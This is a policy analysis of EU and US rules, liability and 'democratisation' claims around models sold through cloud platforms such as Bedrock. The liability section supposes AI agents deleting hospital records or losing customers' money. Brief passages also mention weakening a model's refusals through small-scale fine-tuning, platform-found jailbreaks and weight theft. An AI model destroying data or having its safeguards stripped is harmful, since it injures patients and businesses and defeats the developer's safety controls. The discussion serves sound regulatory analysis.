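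Whether the summary tool is high-risk probably depends on whether it counts as a medical device. If it does, the hospital will have to follow the firm's instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the tool. Until then, the Act requires little of the firm or the hospital.

### Where a hosting platform falls

The EU AI Act defines no role for a company that only hosts another company's model. The closest is the *distributor*, but the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers companies that make an AI *system* available, and the Act has no equivalent for models.

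Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that develops a model and uploads it to a repository hosted by another company is the model's provider. The Commission also counts a model's first release through a cloud service as placing it on the market. Anthropic is therefore very likely the provider of Claude on Bedrock.

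The comparison isn't exact, because a repository only stores a model for others to download, while AWS runs Claude and sometimes reviews prompts. The guidelines contain no example of a managed model service and don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Claude keeps Anthropic's name on Bedrock, and the Act defines a provider partly by whose name the model carries.

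A platform takes on more duties when it sells something of its own.

| Product | Provider of the model | Provider of the system |
|---|---|---|
| The summary tool, using Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic | The software firm |
| The summary tool, using Amazon's Nova on Bedrock | Amazon | The software firm |
| Microsoft's Copilot, using Claude | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Google's own assistant, using Gemini | Google | Google |
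| A tool using a model whose developer has excluded the EU | The tool's maker | The tool's maker |

The last row applies when a developer supplies a model outside Europe and clearly rules out its use in Europe, but a customer builds it into a product and sells the product in Europe.

Bedrock Managed Agents is harder to classify. Its tools and memory make it look more like a system than a model. If it is a system, AWS could be its provider, since it carries the Bedrock name. AWS might also be a distributor when its marketplace lists a finished application such as ChatGPT Enterprise, although the Act's duties for distributors apply only to high-risk systems.

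The high-risk rules could also affect platforms through their contracts. As adopted in 2024, Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. AWS would presumably be such a supplier. If the summary tool proved to be high-risk, the hospital firm would have a legal basis to demand information and access that it can't demand under AWS's standard terms.

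### What a model provider owes

A model provider must give downstream providers enough information to understand the model and meet their own duties. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can obtain more detailed documentation on request, including how the provider tested the model and what it found. The software firm therefore has a right to some documentation, but not to Anthropic's full test results.

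Providers whose models pose *systemic risk* must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

As adopted, Article 55 extends the security duty to the model's physical infrastructure. When Claude runs on Bedrock, AWS owns that infrastructure. If an AWS technician stole the weights, the Commission could hold Anthropic responsible for poor protection, even though Anthropic can't enter the accounts where AWS keeps them. Anthropic therefore has a legal as well as a commercial reason to demand proof of AWS's security.

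The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out measures a provider can follow to meet its duties, though it may comply in another way. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), one commitment requires a provider to assign four tasks within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This should make it harder for Anthropic's departments to blame one another, but it doesn't divide any work between Anthropic and AWS.

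### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict access to a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €30 billion in turnover, that is €900 million.

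The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and saw the process directly.

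One set of requests covered safety and security, including monitoring after release and protection against physical and human threats. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that, by late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had suffered, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed in response. Campaigners and researchers were urging EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

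The division between model and platform limits these investigations. Article 91 lets the Commission demand information from a model's provider. If the Commission wanted to see how someone had misused Claude on Bedrock, it would have to ask Anthropic, which can't see Bedrock's logs.

Complaints are limited in the same way. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that downstream providers, such as the software firm, have a channel for reporting a suspected breach by a model provider, in this case Anthropic. The channel covers the model provider's duties, so it wouldn't help with a complaint about AWS. Patients can't use it, and the Commission's general complaints tool excludes breaches of the model provider's duties.

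### When does a customer become the provider?

A customer that changes a model enough can become the provider of the changed version. In its guidelines, the Commission draws the line at a third of the computing used to train the original:

threshold = training computing ÷ 3

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵.

Ordinary *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a customer's own examples, falls far below this threshold. Training computing is typically proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning doesn't change the model's size, so to reach the threshold a customer would need roughly a third as much data as the developer used.

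Suppose the developer trained this model on 15 trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words). The hospital firm fine-tunes it on 200,000 old discharge summaries of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 600 million tokens, or 0.004 per cent of the original data. This fine-tuning takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. The threshold is more than 8,000 times higher, so the firm would have to go through the summaries 25,000 times to reach it.

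Developers often keep their computing figures private. If a customer can't learn or estimate the figure for a model with systemic risk, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For this model, that limit is stricter than the one based on the actual figure, but the hospital firm would still be about 2,800 times below it.

A customer that crossed the threshold would have to document only its changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the customer would also have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the new version.

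This test relies on computing, which is a poor measure of some dangerous changes. A firm could weaken a model's refusals with a small set of examples and remain far below the threshold. The Commission calls the threshold "indicative" and says what matters is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could in principle treat such a firm as a provider. But its *General FAQ* says customers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third, which would give the firm a good defence.

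It can also be unclear who made the change. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be important when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. On Bedrock, that would suggest that AWS made the change, even though it neither trained Claude nor chose the fine-tuning examples. The question will matter little while fine-tuning stays so far below the threshold.

### California, New York and Illinois

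California and New York set a higher threshold. They regulate *frontier developers*, people or companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The example model, at 3 × 10²⁵, would trigger systemic-risk duties in Europe but fall below the threshold in both states.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
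| Whom it covers | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Large AI developers |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Similar duty, deadline not confirmed |
| Notable addition | Protection for whistleblowers | Registration of large developers | Independent compliance audits |
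| Does it cover a platform that only hosts? | Apparently not | Apparently not | Unclear |

The dates and reporting duties come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The same source describes the Illinois law only briefly, as similar to California's. This suggests that the Illinois law focuses on developers, but it could still include a clause on distributors. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* confirms that New York adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds.

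The definitions exclude the hospital firm. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the revised RAISE Act, a firm is a frontier developer only if it itself uses, or intends to use, the required amount of computing. Fine-tuning a large model doesn't make a customer responsible for the computing someone else used.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft count as frontier developers if they have trained a large enough model. New York law requires a frontier developer to publish a report before "deploying a new frontier model", where deploying a model means making it available to a third party. Read literally, the law might require Google to publish a report on Anthropic's Claude before selling it. But a court would probably limit the duty to Google's own models, because the duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents both refer to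 the developer's own models.

Leaving platforms out weakens incident reporting. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If a person faces imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. But AWS may see the first signs on Bedrock, and these duties do not require AWS to tell anyone. Anthropic's 72 hours would then start only when AWS or someone else told Anthropic. A contract could close this gap by requiring the platform to pass on such signs within hours.

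The New York law also defines a critical incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a thief could copy Claude from a cloud server without triggering that part of the definition. But large developers must publish how they secure "unreleased" weights against internal and external parties. If "unreleased" means not made public by the developer, this duty covers the copies on cloud servers.

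New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, much less than the European maximum. Congress may change the states' role. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a federal bill under revision would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the bill.

### Who compensates an injured patient?

A fine for Anthropic would not compensate a patient who received the wrong dose. In Europe, the patient's best route may be the new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It imposes *strict liability*, so the patient must show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

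The directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December. The summary tool would stay under the old rules if hospitals were already using it by then, although a substantial update could bring it under the new ones.

Some countries may be late in putting the directive into national law. In June, only Hungary had done so, and ten others had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a country takes this step, so a delay could leave some patients with the older rules.

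Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| Harm | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A wrong dose injures a patient | Yes |
| A chatbot causes psychological harm that doctors recognise | Yes |
| An agent deletes a person's private photographs | Yes |
| An agent deletes 400 hospital records | No: the hospital isn't an individual, and the data are professional |
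| An agent loses a customer's money | No: the directive excludes purely financial loss |

The last row already matters. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes, and the directive won't change that. *Agents IA* also reports that a company selling an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people. The software firm would therefore be the most obvious company for the patient to sue.

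The patient could also claim against the maker of a defective component, and Claude would probably count as one. AWS's position is less certain. A distributor is typically liable only if it fails to name its supplier or a responsible company in the EU within a month, and AWS could easily name Anthropic. But the directive also treats some connected digital services as components. The patient could argue that Bedrock is one because the summary tool can't work without it, and that AWS is therefore liable if a fault in Bedrock caused the error. Courts have not yet had a chance to decide this.

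The UK may follow. In October, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products, but it doesn't expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

### Negligence and the limits of contracts

Where strict liability doesn't apply, a victim can often sue for *negligence*. The victim must prove that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A hospital that lost its records might argue that the software firm was careless to run an agent without a backup.

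The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier but withdrew it in 2025, leaving negligence to national law, according to Micallef Grimaud (2026) in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to revive the idea.

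Negligence law can discourage a platform from testing the models it sells. If Amazon's researchers find a jailbreak and AWS keeps selling the model, a victim can point to what Amazon knew. A platform that never tests the model has no such record. Courts can reduce this incentive by treating the failure to test as careless, but a victim would first have to persuade a court that platforms have a duty to test other companies' models. The contracts and laws described above don't clearly impose that duty.

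Contracts can shift a loss between companies, but they have much less effect on a patient, who has signed nothing with AWS or Anthropic. Under the new directive, a company can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the patient can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others.

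The liability limits in the cloud contracts can then limit how much the software firm recovers from the model's developer. Suppose a patient wins €500,000 from the firm for an error that Anthropic's model caused. If the firm paid €60,000 for Claude in the previous year and the contractual cap applies, it can recover at most €60,000 from Anthropic, or 12 per cent of the compensation. The firm or its insurer must pay the other €440,000. Whether a court would enforce the cap depends on the law that governs the contract.

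### The cheapest preventer and the problem of proof

Under one common principle, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost pays for it. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and the others don't waste money on less effective ones. This principle was the basis for arguing that the hospital firm should bear most of the loss from the deleted records.

Which party can prevent harm at the lowest cost can depend on the number of customers. As an invented example, suppose that wrong doses cause an average of €100,000 of harm a year at each firm that builds a summary tool. Each firm could check every dose against the patient's prescription, or the developer could train the model to make fewer such mistakes.

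| Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Cost per €1 of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm adds a dose check | €20,000 | €80,000 | €0.25 |
| The developer improves the model for one firm | €2 million | €10,000 | €200 |
| The developer improves the model for 1,000 firms | €2 million | €10 million | €0.20 |

The developer's precaution would be far too expensive with only one customer, but with more than 800 it is more cost-effective than the dose check. If the two precautions prevent different mistakes, both are worth taking at that scale, and a rule that made only the software firms pay would give the developer too little reason to act. The same reasoning applies to a platform that can fix a fault for all its customers at once.

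The principle is hard to apply after an accident because the cause may be unknown. The model might have misread the notes, the firm's software might have left out the latest prescription, or Bedrock might have cut the answer short. Running the request again may not reveal the cause, since a model can give a different answer the second time. Jahangir and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the same difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of suppliers in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

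The new directive helps the patient with this problem. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The patient can also claim against the firm that sold the tool without first working out which supplier caused the defect. But the firm still has to prove the cause if it wants Anthropic or AWS to share the cost.

Data retention rules make this harder. A patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the injury and who may be responsible for it. AWS keeps Claude prompts for a month at most, if at all, so by the time the firm receives a claim, the only full record may be one the firm kept itself.

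It is therefore reasonable to let the patient claim first from the software firm, which chose the medical use and could have added the dose check. But a small firm might go bankrupt before paying a large claim, so the patient also needs a claim against the developer, which the directive allows if the model was defective. A low contractual cap also removes much of the developer's incentive to fix mistakes that affect thousands of firms. A higher cap for injuries caused by the model would restore some of that incentive, though developers would probably raise their prices or refuse some medical customers.

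Any such arrangement depends on records. The software firm can keep each prompt and answer with the patient's file, under the same protection, along with the exact model version and filter settings. AWS could log faults in its service without storing patients' notes. With both records, an investigator would have a much better chance of telling a model's mistake from a missing prescription or a failure in Bedrock.

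## What is claimed for broad access, and what is said against it?

Companies that sell AI often say they are democratising it. Amazon, for example, writes in its safety framework of continuing to "democratize access to the benefits of AI". Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that people use the word for four different goals. Selling models through cloud platforms serves some of these goals much better than others.

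| What becomes more democratic | Goal | What cloud distribution can change |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | A great deal: more organisations can buy the models |
| Development | More people can help to design and build AI | Something: customers can build applications and fine-tune some models, but can't inspect the weights |
| Profits | More people share in the money AI earns | Little: developers and platforms divide the sales revenue, though customers may profit from what they build |
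| Governance | The people affected influence how companies develop, share and use AI | Nothing by itself |

Seger and colleagues put governance ahead of broad access, because the public might prefer to restrict a technology. In one example, an AI tool that designs medicines would directly help a small number of researchers, but a poisoner could use it to design toxins. A society could let only licensed laboratories use the tool and still make the medicines available to everyone. The authors recommend plainer words, such as "broad accessibility", for people who only mean that anyone can use something.

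Researchers are often as vague as companies about what they mean by "democratization". *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers that use the term and found that 75 per cent gave no goal for it. When authors did give a goal, it was mainly wider access and use.

### More organisations, in systems they already trust

OpenAI's models went on general sale through AWS in June 2026. OpenAI said this removed "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption", the need to get a model through a company's existing security, compliance and purchasing procedures. It also said that together the two companies could help more organisations use advanced AI.

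The main objection is that large firms gain first. OpenAI's announcement quoted customers such as Amgen and Autodesk. In June 2025, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, said customers with mature security practices were adopting generative AI faster, CIO Dive reported. She was making a case for investing in security, but firms with mature security practices tend to be large. Another objection is that familiar systems aren't always safe, because a firm that gives its staff far too much access to its data will probably give its AI application too much as well.

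Customers pay for OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock by the token, with no seat licenses or per-developer commitments, according to AWS's *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available* (2026). A five-person company can therefore start with a few dollars, but it still has to find someone to configure the filters and permissions, and it can't negotiate its contract the way a bank can.

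### A choice of suppliers

Microsoft (2024) published its "AI Access Principles" to promote innovation and competition. They include a promise to make its models and development tools broadly available to software developers. Amazon argued similarly in April 2026 that customers should choose the best model for every use. The trade publication Redmond Channel Partner, in *Microsoft AI Access Principles* (2024), described Microsoft's 11 principles as "more aspirational than legally binding".

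Supporters of broad access expect this choice to lower prices and make customers less dependent on one supplier. In its April announcement, Amazon promised choice but not lower prices. It later matched OpenAI's own rates, so adding a second seller didn't make those models cheaper. Any saving has to come from competition between different models. A shared catalogue helps that competition because a customer can try Claude and GPT under one contract and move to whichever does the job for less.

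A choice of suppliers reduces a customer's dependence only on the supplier it can replace. A firm that uses several developers' models on Bedrock still depends on AWS, and a firm that buys Claude from three clouds still depends on Anthropic. After the June export order, Fable went offline everywhere, so buying it from a second cloud did not help, but a Bedrock customer could switch to GPT-5.5 without leaving AWS.

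Critics worry that every developer will have to go through Amazon, Microsoft or Google to reach business customers. All three also sell their own models. At its re:Invent conference in early December 2026, Amazon launched Ergo, a cheap coding model, and a "smart routing" feature that picks a model based on how hard a question is, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026). If the router can choose Ergo, a slight bias in its settings could move a lot of work to Amazon's model, and a rival developer would find this hard to prove. There is no public evidence of such a bias, and customers' administrators can decide which models each team uses.

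The largest developers can also still reach customers without the cloud platforms. Anthropic made slightly more than half of its sales outside them in the first half of 2026. A new developer without Anthropic's reputation would have much more trouble selling directly, so the objection that platforms act as gatekeepers is strongest for little-known developers.

### Defenders before attackers

When Fable returned to Bedrock, AWS said it was eager to get Mythos-class models "into the hands of defenders". It argued that companies, governments and universities should have a chance to protect their systems before adversaries gain the same abilities. OpenAI also presented its December 2026 agreement with AWS as a way to strengthen companies' cyber defences.

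AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in a speech that this was urgent because the technology industry now records about 18,000 new software vulnerabilities every month, the number it recorded in all of 2020 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security*). The count also goes up when defenders get better at finding flaws, so this roughly twelvefold rise doesn't show that attackers are winning.

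One objection to broad access is that attackers can use the same channels, either by stealing a customer's credentials or by setting up a company of their own. AWS answers that Fable's safeguards deny adversaries significant new security capabilities. If that is true, ordinary defenders who use Fable don't gain many either, since the safeguards often don't distinguish them from attackers. The new defensive abilities come mainly from restricted programmes, such as Mythos and Daybreak Red. "Defenders first" is therefore an argument for vetting customers and delaying general release, and it supports broad access only after defenders have used their head start.

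How long that head start must be depends on how quickly defenders repair the flaws they find. Suppose a software maker uses the new model to find a flaw in its software in 5 days, then takes 10 days to write a repair and 45 to get its customers to install it. If attackers get an equally capable model 30 days after the software maker and also need 5 days to find the flaw, they will find it 25 days before the repair is fully installed.

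days of exposure = defenders' total time − head start − attackers' time

60 − 30 − 5 = 25 days

Without the head start, customers would be exposed for 55 days. If they installed the repair in 20 days instead of 45, a 30-day head start would be just enough to prevent any exposure. A better model doesn't shorten installation much in a hospital that can't switch off its machines to update them.

OpenAI is also funding up to $25 million in AWS credits for cybersecurity work in essential services. If 1,000 organisations shared the full amount equally, each would get $25,000, enough for a lot of scanning but not for the staff to install the repairs.

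### Beyond a few firms and countries

Microsoft and OpenAI said their April 2026 amendment focused on "delivering the benefits of AI broadly". AWS and Anthropic made a more specific offer on 2 December, when they began letting customers run Claude in their own data centres, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026). The customer supplies the building and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines, which it calls an AI Factory. This could help public bodies and companies in countries whose laws require some data to stay on the premises. Organisations planning to use it include the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras.

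An AI Factory solves the problem of where the data goes, but it doesn't help customers in countries where Anthropic refuses to sell. Some of these exclusions have good reasons, such as the risk that a government could force a customer to hand over its access. But a hospital in such a country loses the benefits whatever its intentions. The service also suits organisations that already have a data centre, although Amazon says several of them, such as research institutions in a regulated industry, can share one AI Factory.

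Wider use doesn't necessarily spread the profits. Seger and colleagues quote Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said in 2021 that it would be a failure if most of the value from AI went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all based there. By Scott's standard, success depends on how much value customers keep. A bank that pays $1 million for Claude keeps 80 per cent of the value if it saves $5 million, but only 9 per cent if it saves $1.1 million.

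### Access without a vote

A customer who can use a model has no say in how its developer governs it. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) uses a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld to explain that users gain a *freedom* to use the technology but no *power* over the rules that apply to everyone. The hospital software firm, for instance, can choose Claude, but it can't decide which requests Claude refuses or which countries may buy it.

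Customers have some influence. After Anthropic's data retention policy proved unpopular in June, the company worked with more than 100 of them on an alternative. But these customers, many of them very large, could stop paying, while a patient whose notes were processed by Claude had no similar way to object.

Developers can choose to consult the public, however widely they sell their models. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues call Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI promising first steps, and propose a scale of "Democracy Levels" to measure further progress. One established method is to select a representative group at random, let it question experts, and give it a decision to make. Anthropic could ask such a group who should get Mythos without selling Claude to more customers, and even doubling its sales would not require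 it to consult anyone.

### Structured access as a middle position

*Structured access* means letting people use a model under rules the developer can enforce, without giving them the weights. It lies between publishing the weights and keeping the model private, and the cloud services described so far are examples.

Shevlane points out that a model is both information and a tool. A developer who publishes the weights gives away the information, so users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't take the weights back. Withholding part of the information rarely works. When Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT, they left out the code that produced its text, because the text was often offensive, but users could find substitute code online. Restricting who gets the weights is also risky. Seger and colleagues recount that in 2023 Meta gave the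 weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers and others it judged case by case, and someone leaked them within about a week.

A developer that provides structured access needs two kinds of control. *Use controls* determine who may use the model and for what, and include usage policies, classifiers and account checks. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from altering or copying the model to get around those limits. Shevlane considers the cloud the best place for both, because users don't possess the hardware the model runs on.

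Claude can now run in customers' own data centres. AWS still operates the machines, but they hold the model's weights in memory inside the customer's building, so protecting the weights depends more on AWS's hardware security and less on its guards and locked doors. Amazon says AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements for this arrangement, but its announcement doesn't list them.

Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the developers. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that giving everyone a technology doesn't always make power more equal. Even if everyone could buy handcuffs, he points out, the police would still hold the power of arrest. The second argument is convincing for technologies such as employee-monitoring software, which workers can't use on their boss. It's less convincing for a general-purpose model, which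 a small firm could use to compete with a much larger one.

He also suggests a central hub that would host many developers' models, where experts would decide consistently who gets which capabilities. Bedrock, Foundry and Google Cloud already host many developers' models, but they lack the independent experts and make money from the access they would be judging.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that structured access programmes could entrench existing inequalities among researchers, and recommends standard procedures for granting access.

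### What does a release add?

Almost any useful technology can help a criminal, so the fact that attackers could use a model isn't enough to justify withholding it. The *marginal-risk test* measures what a release adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a version for models with public weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which could also apply to a cloud platform that wants to sell a model:

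1. Specify the threat, such as criminals using the model to break into hospitals.
2. Estimate how much of this happens without the release.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of how much the release would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

How much harm a sales channel adds depends on what attackers could already use. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 successful attacks a year with existing tools. The number rises to 1,100 when a developer starts selling a new model directly, and to 1,110 when a cloud platform sells it too. The model's release added 100 attacks and the cloud platform added 10. The objection that cloud channels serve attackers is therefore weak if those attackers could already buy from the developer, but it becomes stronger if the platform checks its customers less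 carefully than the developer does.

The test can also miss a gradual increase. If each of ten releases makes 5 per cent more attacks possible than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they add 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63). An assessor should therefore compare each release with what was possible on a fixed starting date, as well as with the models already on sale.

Supporters of a release should measure its benefits, like its risks, against what older models can already do. After the Amazon jailbreak, Anthropic argued that older models could find the same flaws, so attackers had gained little. By the same reasoning, defenders would have gained little from using Fable to find those flaws.

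Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing research couldn't establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Open models are now far more capable, so that finding is no evidence that their marginal risk is small today.

### Claims that could prove false

Most of the claims above are too loose to test, because a company could cite almost any growth in sales as proof. The versions below are specific enough that evidence could prove them false.

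| Claim | Statement that could prove false | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| More organisations can use strong models | When a cloud adds a model, more of its small customers start using frontier models | Similar firms on a cloud that doesn't yet sell the model |
| They can use them safely | Customers have fewer data leaks and serious errors per million requests | Similar firms that buy directly from the developer |
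| Choice lowers prices | The cost of completing a fixed set of tasks falls faster when more suppliers compete | The same tasks in a period or market with fewer suppliers |
| Choice reduces dependence | A customer can replace its model or its cloud within a week without losing quality | The same customer's switching time before it had the choice |
| Defenders gain first | Organisations with early access repair more flaws before anyone exploits them | Similar organisations without early access |
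| New channels add little risk | Attackers succeed no more often after a platform starts selling a model | What the same attackers can do with tools already available |
| Benefits spread | Small firms and customers outside the richest countries receive a growing share of the value | Their share a year earlier, counting excluded countries |
| The people affected have a say | A public consultation changes a rule about access | The rule the developer had planned before it consulted anyone |

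OpenAI's staggered release offers a way to test the first claim. Its models went on general sale at AWS in June 2026 but reached Google's customers only in October, in a private preview. Suppose that, between those dates, the share of small firms using any frontier model rose from 20 to 30 per cent among AWS customers and from 20 to 26 per cent among Google customers. If nothing else affected the two groups differently, the models' availability on AWS could explain about 4 percentage points of the 10-point rise among AWS customers.

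Present programmes do not allow a fair test of whether access helps defenders repair flaws faster, because developers give early access to organisations with strong security teams, which would probably repair flaws faster anyway. If more qualified organisations apply than a programme can admit at once, the developer could choose the first group by lottery and compare its repair times with those of the applicants still waiting.

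## How can claims about access be measured, and what do the measurements show?

"Access" can mean four different things, and a company can improve one while the others stay the same. *Availability* is whether a particular customer can get a model at all, and *affordability* is whether the customer can pay for as much use as it needs. *Use* is who runs the model and how much. *Benefit* is how much better off those users are for having used the model.

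| Quantity | A useful measure | Where to get it | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Share of intended customers who could send a first request within a week | Lists of regions and countries, approval rates, test purchases | Counting the models in a catalogue |
| Affordability | Cost of finishing a fixed task, as a share of the customer's income or budget | Price lists and trial runs | Comparing prices per token |
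| Use | Share of people or firms that use a model, and how much | Surveys, device data, developers' and platforms' records | Treating one developer's or one channel's traffic as the whole |
| Benefit | Change in output, costs or errors, compared with similar people or firms without the model | Experiments and business records | Treating use, or users' own estimates, as proof of benefit |

AWS's channel chief, Ruba Borno, said that Bedrock has "over a hundred models" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*). That figure describes availability, but a hospital that must keep its data in Europe needs to know how many of those models it can run there.

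### Regions and prices

OpenAI's models went on general sale at AWS in June 2026, but only in the United States. GPT-5.5 was available in one region and GPT-5.4 in two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services*. On 17 August, AWS added routing for GPT-5.6 that spreads requests across several US regions or across the world (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026)). AWS said this would increase capacity and lower costs. The new routing doesn't help the European hospital, because worldwide routing can send a request outside Europe.

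OpenAI also opened other routes to its models that year. One is through Oracle, which sells access to OpenAI's own API (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive 'Scale'*).

| Route to OpenAI's models | When it opened | Known limits in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | Before 2026 | European data zone available |
| Amazon Bedrock | Preview in April 2026, general sale in June | US regions at first; US and worldwide routing for GPT-5.6 from August |
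| Google Cloud | October 2026 | Private preview, with a few pilot customers in November |
| Oracle Marketplace | 2026 | Customers in the United States |

Prices vary less between sellers than availability does. Before negotiated discounts, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cost the same on Bedrock as from OpenAI, and Claude costs the same on Claude Platform on AWS as from Anthropic. Claude's price depends more on location than on the seller, because the regional options described earlier add 10 per cent.

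A lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 50,000 tokens to write a report, while another costs $5 per million and uses 150,000. The report costs $0.50 with the first model and $0.75 with the second.

Affordability also depends on income. The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026) gives income per person as $2,702 a year in India and about $90,000 in the United States. A subscription at $20 a month would take 8.9 per cent of that income in India and 0.3 per cent in the United States. Selling the model on another cloud at the same dollar price doesn't narrow that gap.

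Subsidies can help only those who qualify. OpenAI's $25 million in AWS credits for essential services is allocated at $50,000 per eligible customer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026). The credits are enough for 500 customers and expire on 31 March 2027.

### Use by country

Anthropic publishes the *Anthropic Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Its usage index compares places of different sizes:

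usage index = share of Claude use ÷ share of working-age population

A country's score is its share of all Claude use divided by its share of the world's working-age people, so a score of 1 means that use is proportional to population. Anthropic reported that Australia had 1.6 per cent of use and a score of 4.1 in February 2026, which implies that it had about 0.39 per cent of the world's working-age people.

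In November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 26 June 2026 as the date of the last update to its country data. The values below come from El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*, except Tunisia's, which comes from THD's *IA : la Tunisie se classe 48e sur 121 pays*.

| Country | Usage index |
|---|---|
| Australia | 6.40 |
| Singapore | 5.81 |
| Switzerland | 5.02 |
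| Luxembourg | 4.85 |
| New Zealand | 4.84 |
| Uruguay | 1.89 |
| Tunisia | 1.40 |
| Brazil | 0.96 |
| Mexico | 0.63 |
| Haiti | 0.14 |

Australians used Claude about 46 times as much per working-age person as Haitians did. Australia rose from seventh place in February to first in June, but this may be partly due to a change in method. The February figures came from one week of conversations on Claude.ai. For June, Anthropic sampled continuously and included Cowork, its product for longer tasks.

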